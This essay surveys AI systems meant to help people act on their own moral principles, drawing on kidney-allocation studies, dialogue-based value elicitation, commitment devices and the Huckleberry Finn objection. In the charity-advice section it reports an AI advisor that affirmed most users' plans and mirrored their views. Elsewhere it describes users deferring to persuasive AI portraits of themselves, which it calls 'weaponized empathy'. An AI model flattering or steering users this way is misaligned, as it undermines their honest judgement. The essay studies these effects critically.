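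The update might also be correct. Flora may have realised, while booking, that the ceremony mattered to her more than she had thought. Or the train may have been full. The ticket alone doesn't show which happened.

John's case is worse because no change to his weights would describe him correctly. Klincewicz expects John to protest if the system lowers his weight for fairness, and John would have a point. He may be scrupulously fair to his white colleagues, and a lower weight would then give him worse advice about them without making him any more likely to report the officer. His fault is in whom he is fair to, which the list doesn't record.

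Relying only on what people say about themselves also has problems. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people over several days which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They then asked those who had finished all five sessions how much each feature of the patients had influenced them, and compared the answers with the influence estimated from their choices. The gap was largest among people who chose most consistently, who relied on few features but reported that many mattered. The difference between groups was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared when the team compared rankings instead of scores. A gap also doesn't prove that anyone was pretending, since a feature can matter to someone and still rarely decide a case.

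Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) helps explain why people's conduct can differ from what they say. It divides preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Buying a plane ticket may mostly reflect an immediate want, while answers to a questionnaire may mostly reflect an abstract value. Both preferences are Flora's, but a supportive system has reason to favor her commitments, since she asked for help with those. When her conduct departs from them, it could tell her so and ask whether she has changed her mind. O'Neill and colleagues similarly propose that the system point out conflicts between a person's moral outlook and her actions, though John could still answer that he sees no conflict.

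### The same question twice

Asking a person about their principles helps only if their answers would be much the same next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) tested this with questions about kidney patients. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (*How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, 2021) had already used kidney allocation as the test case for a method of building human morality into AI.

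Participants judged sixty pairs of fictional patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came back in every session, in a varying order so that people would be less likely to recognise them. Three were meant to be easy and three hard. This is one of the hard pairs from the larger of the two studies:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
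| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

The 52 people in the analysis chose Patient A 53% of the time, and on average each person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Results were similar for the other two hard pairs, but on the easy pairs people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. Only five people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

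Carelessness probably doesn't explain much of this inconsistency. A pop-up window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the hard pairs, they also took longer when they gave an answer different from their usual one. They wavered most when the weights estimated from their choices gave the two patients similar totals. Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving doesn't really contradict herself by choosing different ones on different days.

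This is awkward for a designer, though, because close cases are the most informative. If Flora says she wouldn't fly to another city to buy a hat, her answer reveals almost nothing about how much the climate matters to her. To find that out, the system has to ask about close choices like the wedding, where her answer is least likely to last.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often the models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of different people on 73%. These two figures are not directly comparable, because each single-session model learned from about sixty answers, whereas the models for comparing different people learned from all of a person's sessions. Even for simulated participants who followed fixed rules without exception,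 single-session models of the same participant agreed only 89% of the time. The drop from 89% to 80% is a better guide to how much people changed.

Keswani and colleagues ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Those with steadier answers increasingly relied on the feature that mattered most to them. In a group of 153 participants, both the answers and the estimated weight given to each feature kept changing. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest group.

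A person who chooses between hypothetical kidney patients over a week may start to focus on one feature of the patients because she has worked out what she believes, or because she is tired of reading about them. A system should follow the change only in the first case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't reveal people's reasons. People's judgments may be more stable on matters they have lived with, such as whether to eat meat, than on hypothetical choices between strangers.

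### Reasons that don't fit a sum

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked twenty members of the public to explain how they would choose which patient should get a kidney. Half of the participants applied thresholds to the patients' features, or transformed the features in some other way, before weighing them. One thought that a patient with two dependents had no stronger claim than a patient with one, because a child's suffering at losing a parent was enormous either way. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, after the interviewers told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others counted only young dependents, or gave time on the waiting list more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

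A model with one fixed weight for each feature can't represent these views. For example, if a person cares only whether a patient has dependents, the model would give the number of dependents a middling weight, which would be too high for comparing one child with two and too low for comparing one child with none.

More flexible models can learn thresholds, and those that Boerstler and colleagues trained on each participant's answers were about 90% accurate on average. That might be enough to predict more choices of the same kind. But a supportive system has to apply the user's reasons to situations unlike the ones it learned from, and a model can predict her choices between kidney patients very well without capturing those reasons.

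Asking for the weights directly didn't solve the problem either. Many interviewees said that weighing features described their thinking best, but they could only say which mattered more, not by how much. That is a difficulty for a system that begins by asking for numbers between 0 and 1. Four of the twenty also changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while discussing it. One first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, then began to treat it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant.

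### Working it out in conversation

If people discover what they think by giving reasons, a system might work better if it asks for them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that asks users for their reasons and produces a personal "reward model", which judges an AI agent's behaviour by one user's standards.

In the first study, 21 participants judged whether an agent was behaving respectfully as it moved around a small grid of orchards, picking apples and collecting garbage. The system showed each participant a few varied examples and asked for verdicts and explanations. A language model then guessed which features the participant was relying on, suggested others, and asked whether they mattered. The system then asked about the example the model was least certain about. The model used the whole conversation to judge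 new examples.

Even in this tiny world, people meant different things by respect. They used twelve features in total. One participant cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features.

The resulting models predicted participants' verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 68%, where guessing scores about 50%. A version without the reflective dialogue reached 59%. In a second study, in which nine participants judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, the models scored 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. Small neural networks, each trained on thirty of one participant's verdicts, did worse than the dialogue system in the orchard study, at 59%, but much better in the car study, at 79%. The dialogue system's clearest advantage was needing only four to six examples. It also ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so a current model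 might do considerably better.

However, participants gave the verdicts for the test after the dialogue, and some said the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from participants' views moving closer to the system's description of them, which would have made their verdicts easier to predict.

### Are values found or formed?

Whether this influence is a fault depends partly on whether the participants had a definition of respect before anyone asked. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that people generally lack the stable set of values that an advisor would need to record. They cite research that explains judgement by two interacting brain systems, one that attaches learned values directly to actions and one that estimates each action's consequences. The relative influence of the two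 systems varies with time, experience, task complexity and other factors, so the same person can judge similar situations differently. Liu and colleagues conclude that a person is never free enough of bias to enter her "true" values into an advisor, and that she reconstructs her values as she needs them, from her surroundings and the options available.

They also think this variation is useful. Any mental picture of a situation leaves something out, and no objective standard makes one the best, so people need to be able to emphasise different things at different times. An advisor that held Flora to last year's weights would treat this flexibility as a defect. She could update the weights herself, but she might not notice that her values had changed until she had acted on outdated advice.

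Liu and colleagues add that people often misunderstand how their own moral judgement works. Blame seems to depend more on causation, intention and harm, and praise more on motive, but most people assume that the two mirror each other. Liu and colleagues think praise and blame serve different social purposes, so someone who asked an advisor to help her assign them in the same way might be asking for something that wouldn't work.

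They are probably right that no moment is free of bias, but that isn't enough to establish their objection. A person who is rested and knows the facts is better placed to say what she believes than one who has just lost an argument. Flora can also look back at something she said in anger and disown it, so she doesn't count all her judgements equally. The objection is much stronger against a design that asks for a person's weights only once. Liu and colleagues thought that an advisor that could adapt to every shift in context might amount to artificial general intelligence. Current language models adapt to context fairly well, but someone still has to say which shifts they should follow.

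Kanwal and Tran argue that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. They cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. People's preferences also vary depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their original preference was weak. The close comparisons that reveal most about a person are therefore also the most likely to change her preferences. Kanwal and Tran accept that some influence is unavoidable, but they want designers to make sure that people endorse the changes on reflection and that the changes don't come from manipulation.

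The kidney studies suggest that people already hold some values when asked about them and are still forming others. Participants almost always gave the same answers to the easy pairs, so they came with some settled views. They were less settled on how to weigh the things they cared about when these conflicted. A system could reasonably rely on Flora's view that promises matter, but treat its estimate of how much they matter compared with the climate as provisional.

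### A model of oneself

In 2024 Giubilini, Savulescu and three colleagues proposed a design for people whose values shift and who may not know them well. Earlier designs required users to know their principles before they started. This one would train a language model on a person's writing and other information about her. The model would infer her values and how they have changed, then describe them so that she could understand herself better. It could also help her think about what kind of person she wants to become.

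The proposal answers part of Liu and colleagues' objection, because the model can take in new material as she changes. But its source material is a problem, since people present themselves differently to a manager, a sister and strangers online. Old messages may also express views the writer has since abandoned. A model could predict very well what she would say without showing which of her statements she would stand by.

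*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that tested part of this idea with conversations instead of past writing. Twenty people talked with a chatbot called Day for a month, and a language model inferred their values from the conversations. In interviews, the participants compared the result with their own answers to a 57-item questionnaire. About 64% of the model's ratings were within one point of the participant's own, which is a lenient test on a six-point scale.

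Five of the twenty preferred the AI's portrait to their own. One realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another said she always picked answers in the middle, which she attributed to Korean norms for answering surveys. In cases like these, the conversations may well have been better evidence than the questionnaire.

Other participants found the model's written reasoning so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves. Several noticed at the time that they were deferring to the machine. A user's preference for the AI's description of her is therefore weak evidence that the description is accurate. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which the memory and personalisation that make a system feel helpful become a means of persuasion. One precaution would be to have the user write down her own view, with examples, before she sees the model's.

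The study also tested whether a model could answer questions about values in a participant's voice. Answers based on the participant's chats matched her views 77% of the time, compared with 25% for a version with her values inverted. It is fairly easy to tell someone apart from her opposite, however, and the result would be more impressive if the model could distinguish her from a close friend who agrees with her about most things.

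### A record of someone's morals

A short list of weights reveals little about a person, but a model trained on ten years of her messages, or a conversation in which she explains why she once lied to her husband, could reveal a great deal. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a landlord who wants to know whether an applicant respects property, and a person who wonders whether their fiancée secretly thinks occasional cheating is acceptable. Employers, divorce lawyers and the police would be interested too. Thieves could use the records for blackmail, and governments could use them to identify dissidents.

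O'Neill and colleagues point out that, until now, other people could learn about someone's morals only in pieces, from her behaviour, rumours and what she chose to tell them. Making a complete account available could do harm even if no crime were involved. People tolerate moral disagreement less than other kinds, so friendships might end over views that would otherwise never have come up. The records could also expose people who never used such a system. If the records showed that people who buy certain things tend to hold certain moral views, a company could guess the views of anyone who bought the same things.

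Some of those guesses would be wrong, and so would some entries in the user's own record. A landlord who saw a low weight for respecting property in an applicant's record might not know that the system had inferred it from a few close choices, which the applicant might have made differently the next day.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that new laws, new social norms and technical safeguards against hacking and reuse could reduce these risks. Many countries already protect related information, such as religious affiliation and voting records. They advise caution about highly personalised assistants until moral data has comparable protections.

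Designers could also limit what the system keeps. It might store the record only on the user's own device, let her read and correct it, and delete the conversations once it had extracted her principles. But deleting them would remove explanations she could use to check whether the system had understood her. Encryption could keep a thief from reading the record, but it wouldn't help if a divorce court ordered her to hand it over, so some of the protection would have to come from the law.

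## Getting from judgement to action

Suppose a system has worked out Flora's principles correctly, and she agrees with its advice not to order the roast beef. But then the waiter arrives, the beef at the next table smells wonderful, and she orders it anyway. There is no missing fact or faulty inference for the system to correct.

Lara and Deckers concede that their assistant could only give people better-founded judgements, and could not directly cure a weak will or calm a strong emotion. But they argue that better judgements may change motives indirectly. People sometimes come to care about new things after hearing a good argument, and virtual reality could make the effects of a choice on distant people more vivid. Lara and Deckers also expect people to trust a machine with a good record more than they trust human advisers, and to take pride in a decision they reached themselves.

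This reply suits someone whose motives are weak because she only loosely grasps her reasons, but Flora grasps hers well enough. A virtual visit to a feedlot might put her off beef for a month, but only by making her feel something new, since she had already accepted the argument. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) similarly argues that inspiring people to act morally improves their motivation, while merely telling them how to act does not, though Flora may need something more modest than inspiration at lunch.

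### Four kinds of help

Flora may not be thinking about cattle when the waiter comes, in which case a reminder would be enough. Savulescu and Maslen's design includes a prompter for this. O'Neill and colleagues quote some of its sample questions, including whether the act would cross a line the user promised not to cross and whether she expects to feel shame or remorse afterwards. Klincewicz doubts that prompts add much, because a person who already cares about gender bias, say, can reflect on it without a machine. But people care about many things that they aren't thinking about at a given moment. In practice, the prompt also has to arrive before Flora orders, and she will soon silence the prompts if they ask about shame at every meal.

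Stress or lack of sleep can keep a person from acting on her principles. Savulescu and Maslen's "moral environment monitor" would warn her of such states, so that she could postpone the decision or compensate. In one of their examples, sleep deprivation and high testosterone make people more likely to judge as utilitarians would, and the system warns the user that her present view may not match her more enduring principles. O'Neill and colleagues add that a user who learned from these warnings which conditions help her decide well could eventually do without them.

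However, a warning doesn't show that the tired person's judgement is wrong. The monitor is for people who want to be stopped, and a warning can backfire with others. Klincewicz points out that a man who grew up settling disputes with his fists may take a warning that he is getting angry as a cue to get ready for a fight.

Other people fail to act because they have never worked out how. Savulescu and Maslen propose a "moral organizer" that helps the user plan how to meet her moral goals. Software can sometimes find ways to act that nobody could find alone. *Software for Moral Enhancement* (2016) gives the example of programs that match kidney donors. A woman whose kidney doesn't suit her mother gives it to a stranger, and someone else in the chain gives one to her mother. A medical centre in California carried out a six-way exchange in 2015.

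Flora's plan can be much smaller. She might decide that if the waiter turns to her, she will order the quinoa without opening the menu again. Psychologists call this kind of plan an implementation intention. It ties a specific act to a specific cue, so she doesn't have to deliberate again when the cue comes.

If she can see the temptation coming, she can also make it harder to give in. *Software for Moral Enhancement* imagines a search engine that hides every product the user considers unethical, so that none of them can tempt her. But the filter would also hide the news that a company had improved its farms. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) describes a gentler device, a "friction gate" for augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the user's surroundings. In the example, a person sees a calendar with her recovery weeks highlighted, and the system prompts her to confirm before she overrides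 a rest day. At the other extreme, she could hand over money that she loses if she breaks her rule.

Unlike reminders, warnings and plans, a commitment device works by making Flora less free to order what she likes. Its designer therefore has to explain why her decision to set it up in January should override what she wants at the table in June.

### The authority of the earlier self

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and when he begs for release, they bind him tighter, as he had ordered beforehand.

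Most readers think the crew did the right thing. Ulysses was better placed to judge when he gave his first order, because he knew that the song would overwhelm his judgement, that the effect would soon pass, and that he would then be glad of the ropes. Coming first isn't enough to give an order priority, since otherwise any old resolution would override any new one. Roast beef is a weaker temptation than the Sirens' song, but the same reasoning applies if Flora would disown her order by the evening.

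The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of the will suggests a different defence, which doesn't give Flora's January self any special authority over her present self. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt observes that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants that desire not to move him to act. If Flora wants the beef and at the same moment wants that desire not to move her, a device that blocks the order serves a desire she has now.

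Gary Watson's well-known objection to Frankfurt is that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should take priority over other desires. Someone might want to be rid of his compassion, for example, because he thinks it makes him look weak. This is a serious problem for a theory of free will, but it matters less for a supportive system, which can help with the desires its user endorses after thinking about them, without assuming that higher-order desires are always wiser.

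Both defences assume that the user's considered view has stayed the same. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which it changes. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, whatever he says later. In middle age he asks her to consent.

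The defence that worked for Ulysses doesn't work well here, because the older man has had years to think, his new opinion won't pass by the evening, and he may never thank his wife for holding him to the document. The young man probably thought that property clouds the mind as surely as the Sirens do, and one could defend his wife on that ground. But then almost any change of opinion that comes with age could count as clouded judgement.

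Frankfurt's account gives the document even less support. The older man wants to keep the land and is content to be moved by that want. The young man wanted his future self to have a different will, but the older man no longer shares that desire.

So a system that enforced the young man's instructions would not be helping the older man act on his own principles. His new principles may well be worse, but having worse principles is a different fault from weakness of will. The answer would change if he had promised the land to the peasants, because they could then hold him to it whatever he had come to believe. A person can drop a resolution made only to himself, because no one else can hold him to it.

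### Telling a change of mind from weakness

The system can't settle the matter by asking Flora at the table whether she has changed her mind, since Ulysses would have said yes while he heard the Sirens. It also can't assume that she hasn't, because people's values often change. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, the 2024 proposal for a model trained on a person's own writing, takes this as a starting point.

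Her views when no beef is in front of her are better evidence. If she has really concluded that eating local beef is acceptable, she should still think so the next morning, and she should stop disapproving when her brother orders it. She should also want to change the rule permanently, since someone who is merely tempted tends to want an exception for tonight. She may also be able to point to something she has learned, such as how the farm treats its cattle. None of these signs is conclusive, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do, and someone who lapses every Friday may be slowly changing her mind.

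A designer could build the most useful of these tests into the commitment itself. Flora could cancel any rule at any time, but the cancellation would take effect two days later unless she withdrew it. She would probably withdraw it if she was only tempted, and if she had changed her mind, the delay would have made her miss one dinner.

The delay would be a mistake at her grandmother's house, though, where Flora might see how hurt her grandmother is and realise that her rule should have had an exception. She would need to override it immediately. Piumsomboon wants users to keep a general right to contest and override a system's help. That seems correct for most moral commitments, because the reason for breaking one may appear only in the moment. However, an instant override gives little protection against a strong temptation, so a recovering gambler might reasonably choose the delay. It also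 matters which mistake is easier to undo. Flora can eat beef next week if the system wrongly stops her today, but if it wrongly sends her savings to a charity, she probably can't get them back.

### Whether such help changes behaviour

Researchers have tested if-then plans in hundreds of experiments. They usually report the effect as a standardised difference, *d*, the gap between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread within a group. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a 2006 analysis by Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran that found a *d* of 0.65 across achievement, relationships and health. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of the people without one.

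Many estimates for particular behaviours are smaller. The same article cites a review of planning and health in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour, but only 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively. For healthy eating, *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* lists three earlier estimates of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26. Correcting for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish successes, reduced the last estimate to 0.12. Those analyses also included looser kinds of planning. In *The effect of forming implementation intentions on alcohol consumption*, plans reduced weekly drinking by a *d* of 0.14, and every study had a high risk of bias.

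The largest analysis, with 642 comparisons, was more encouraging. Its estimated effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated. A supportive system could easily help with the form and the rehearsal. But plans work less well for people who only half want to keep a resolution, and they need the most help.

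Eating and drinking are health outcomes, even if someone might change either for moral reasons. The closest thing to moral conduct in this research is probably how people treat each other. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* reports an overall effect of 0.31 across interpersonal behaviour, schoolwork and health. The estimate dropped to 0.18 without small studies with unusually large effects, but rose to 0.52 without the studies at high risk of bias, so it is hard to know which figure to believe. Tying an act to a cue should work whatever the act is for. But it may matter that keeping an inconvenient promise mostly benefits someone else, whereas eating more fruit benefits the person who does it.

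Trials of commitment devices also tend to focus on health and money. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account where they could deposit their own money for six months. They got it back if they then passed a nicotine test, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% accepted, so most people who could use a commitment device apparently don't want one. Even so, smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who didn't, which suggests a large effect on the few who signed up.

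Anna Breman's *Give More Tomorrow* (2011) measured charitable giving, an outcome that is easier to call moral. Working with a Swedish charity, Breman asked regular donors to increase their monthly gifts. On average, donors agreed to larger increases when these would begin a couple of months later rather than immediately. The donors could still cancel, so the commitment was loose, but it let them decide before they had to pay more.

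Language models can help people make better plans, though a better plan doesn't guarantee more determination to carry it out. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) had 543 people set a personal goal, such as running a marathon or getting a promotion, with one of five chatbots. The simplest chatbot asked two fixed questions, while the most extensive gave step-by-step guidance, suggestions and feedback on what the user had written. Raters scored the resulting if-then plans from 0 to 4, and the average was 0.85 with the simplest chatbot and 3.24 with the most extensive. Feedback accounted for much of the difference, while suggestions didn't improve the plans.

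But people who used the fullest chatbot reported a weaker intention to carry out their plans, by about half a standard deviation. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that spelling out a plan may have made people notice how much effort it would take, or that the goal may have begun to feel less like their own. Noticing the effort early might be useful, since it lets people choose a resolution they will keep. But making a goal feel less like someone's own would be a failure in a system meant to support them. The experiment didn't track what people did after they reported their intentions, so it can't show which group went on to do more.

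*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) followed up with people two weeks after they had set their goals. It found that AI help improved their progress, which it attributes to social accountability, the feeling of having to justify oneself to someone. A chatbot might produce this feeling by asking about the user's goal and scheduling a time to ask how it went. Flora might skip the beef partly because she doesn't want to tell the app that she ate it. This motive is less noble than concern for cattle, but people have long relied on friends to hold them to their goals in the same way.

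The results for exercise are less encouraging. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, with or without a language-model coach. Both groups became more active, and the proportion who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled, but the coach gave no clear advantage. People who had it spent more than five times as long in the app, enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. The study was too small to detect a modest difference in activity, and Jörke and colleagues think the change in attitude might bring benefits later. Kindness to oneself is probably a healthy response to a missed run, but it may be less fitting when a lapse hurts someone else, as it might if Flora missed her sister's wedding.

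### Splitting £97 with a charity

One experiment with an AI advisor did measure a moral choice with real money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, others discussed it with another participant, and a third group decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors, and everyone knew which kind of advisor they were supposed to have.

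| | AI advice | Human advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gift | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| How trustworthy the advisor seemed (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| How rational the advisor seemed (1–7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Conversations in which the advisor affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |

People clearly preferred the AI. They found its advice better and more convincing, and they said it had changed their minds slightly more. It also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisors and gave more facts about the charity. But the differences in average gifts were not statistically significant. Before the chat, people said how much they would give, and this strongly predicted how much they gave afterwards.

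The result doesn't prove that AI advice has no effect. On average, the AI group gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, but the margin of error is nearly £6 either way, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. Individual changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, and a handful of people changed their gifts by more than £50 after talking to an advisor. Still, if the AI made people much more generous overall, the experiment should have shown it.

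This result is a problem for Lara and Deckers, who hoped that people's greater trust in machines would make moral reasoning with a machine more effective. Participants trusted the machine more but did not give more to charity. One reason may be that its replies rarely encouraged them to. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, its answer was to give the whole £97 to charity in all twenty tries. When it named an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model had adapted to the users' own views. It never challenged a user's plan outright, and the human advisors challenged only 3% of plans.

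A supportive system would have helped people give what they thought they ought to give. Nobody in the experiment had told the advisor what that was, and its instructions didn't mention the user's principles. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish someone who gave £20 as planned and saw nothing wrong with keeping the rest from someone who planned to give £20 but believed she should give away half of any windfall. Only the second person had a lapse to correct. In a fairer test, researchers would ask people weeks beforehand how much of an unexpected sum they think they ought to give, and let them choose whether they want a reminder or a binding pledge. The researchers would then offer the money and measure how far each person fell short of her own figure.

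## When the principles themselves are wrong

If a reminder closed that gap completely, everyone would give exactly what they thought they ought to give. Many people would give more than they do now. But a man who thinks he owes strangers nothing, and who usually gives £20 because pictures of sick children upset him, would keep the whole £97, and this would also count as an improvement on the test.

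The main objection to supportive systems starts from people like him. It has three premises:

1. Moral improvement means acting more rightly.
2. A supportive system only makes a person's acts fit the principles that person already holds.
3. Some of the principles people hold are wrong.

The objection concludes that a supportive system makes some users' conduct worse.

This argument has a gap, because a wrong principle can recommend the right act. In *Moral Worth*, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly (2002) imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because of his principle. A system that helped Ron keep to his principle might save her life.

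So the objection also depends on the premise that some people with wrong principles act better when they don't follow them. The standard example comes from a novel.

### Huckleberry Finn's weak will

Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884) begins in Missouri in the 1830s or 1840s. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, has run away from his violent father and is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach free territory, Jim talks happily about getting his wife and children out of slavery too. Huck is appalled at himself, because his society regards slaves as property and he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done him harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck begins to feel sick. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the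 raft is white or black, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out, and says "white". He returns to the raft believing he was too weak to do the right thing.

Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads Huck's failure to turn in Jim, who is escaping slavery, as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, by which he means any kind of fellow feeling. Huck has arguments only for obeying his conscience. He never reasons that nobody can own a person, or that friendship matters more than property. He loses his resolve because of what Jim says to him. By his own standards Huck is weak-willed, and this weakness leads him to do the right thing.

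The tools for strengthening the will would therefore have worked against Jim. Savulescu and Maslen's prompter asks whether the user expects to feel remorse, and Huck would have said yes. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest adding sensors that tell people when their emotions might distort a decision, and these would have registered Huck's distress as he paddled away. An if-then plan such as "if anyone asks about the man on the raft, I will say he is black" might have done the most damage.

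Huck decides after this to give up morality and do whatever is easiest at the time. Bennett thinks that is a mistake, even for someone as kind as Huck. Sympathy lapses when people are angry, depressed or self-absorbed, and principles can still guide them then. Sympathy can also mislead, as when a mother keeps the doctor away from her sick child because the child is frightened. Bennett recommends having principles but checking them against one's sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen did something like this when his experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist.

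Bennett treats Huck's sympathy as a mere feeling, but Arpaly thinks it may have been more than that. On this reading, travelling with Jim has given Huck plenty of evidence that Jim is a person just like him, although Huck never consciously draws that conclusion. Arpaly uses the term "inverse akrasia" (akrasia is Greek for weakness of will) for cases where someone does the right thing against their own best judgement. People deserve moral praise when they act for the reasons that make an act right, even if they don't recognise them as moral reasons, so Huck deserves praise and Ron doesn't.

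Sliwa (2016) holds instead that an act has moral worth only if the person knows it is right, and Huck did not know that protecting Jim was right. The objection to supportive systems doesn't depend on this dispute, because Huck was right to protect Jim however much credit he deserves. But if Arpaly is correct about what motivated him, a system that treated his reluctance to turn Jim in as a distortion would have discarded the best moral evidence he had.

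Arpaly, in a later paper also called *Moral Worth*, compares two people who have always acted well. A clever teacher convinces both that morality requires something they had rightly refused to do. Diana, who cares above all about doing whatever is right, starts doing it. Deirdre, who cares about the things that make acts right, such as other people's wellbeing, keeps refusing, even if that means being immoral. A supportive system makes its users behave more like Diana. This protects a user with sound principles when she is tired or tempted, but it makes a user with bad principles more dangerous. People can hold bad principles without being cruel or stupid. Arpaly points out that the people of the American South who accepted slavery were not suffering from a mass mental disorder.

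### How good a guide is sympathy?

People with bad principles don't reliably have good feelings, so telling them to follow their feelings is not a reliable remedy. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that Huck himself is an example. In the last part of the novel, Jim is a prisoner in a cabin, and Huck's friend Tom Sawyer turns the rescue into a game that lasts for weeks. The boys fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck goes along with it and shows no concern for Jim's suffering.

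Even in the canoe episode, Huck feels nothing for Jim's enslaved wife and children, but he does feel for the stranger who owns the children and might lose them. Clarke concludes that Huck's moral beliefs shape his sympathies, so his sympathies can't reliably correct those beliefs.

One of Bennett's other examples supports Clarke. Bennett describes Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, as a man who felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it out of a warped sense of duty. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, points out that in the speech Bennett relies on, Himmler said Germans owed decency only to people of their own blood. Holton finds no evidence that Himmler ever felt sympathy for the people he persecuted. A principle about who deserves moral concern can remove the feelings that might have led someone to question it.

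Holton also doubts that Huck had reached a firm verdict against himself. When Twain read the episode to audiences in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Twain described the story as a collision between a sound heart and a deformed conscience. On Holton's reading, Twain saw conscience as a monitor that checks behaviour against whatever moral code a person has picked up, good or bad, and sometimes against several conflicting codes. That description also fits a supportive system. But Twain didn't think people would be better off without a conscience. Holton cites a Twain story in which a man kills his conscience and then murders thirty-eight people in two weeks.

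Holton sets aside the chapters Clarke relies on, because they seem to abandon any careful portrait of Huck's mind. In any case, a novel couldn't settle how often sympathy beats principle. But the disagreement helps show that one would need to know how well a real user acts when she follows her principles and how well she acts when she doesn't.

### When more conformity helps

A simple calculation makes the comparison explicit. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a person follows her principles in a share *c* of her choices. She acts rightly with probability *p* when she follows them and with probability *q* when she departs from them. Then

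share of right acts = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*q* = *q* + *c*(*p* − *q*)

The second form shows that raising *c* helps only if *p* is greater than *q*. Here is what happens to four imaginary people when a supportive system raises *c* from 0.6 to 0.9:

| Person | *p* | *q* | Right acts before | Right acts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good principles, mixed lapses | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Bad principles, kinder lapses | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
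| Good principles, even better lapses | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Bad principles, worse lapses | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

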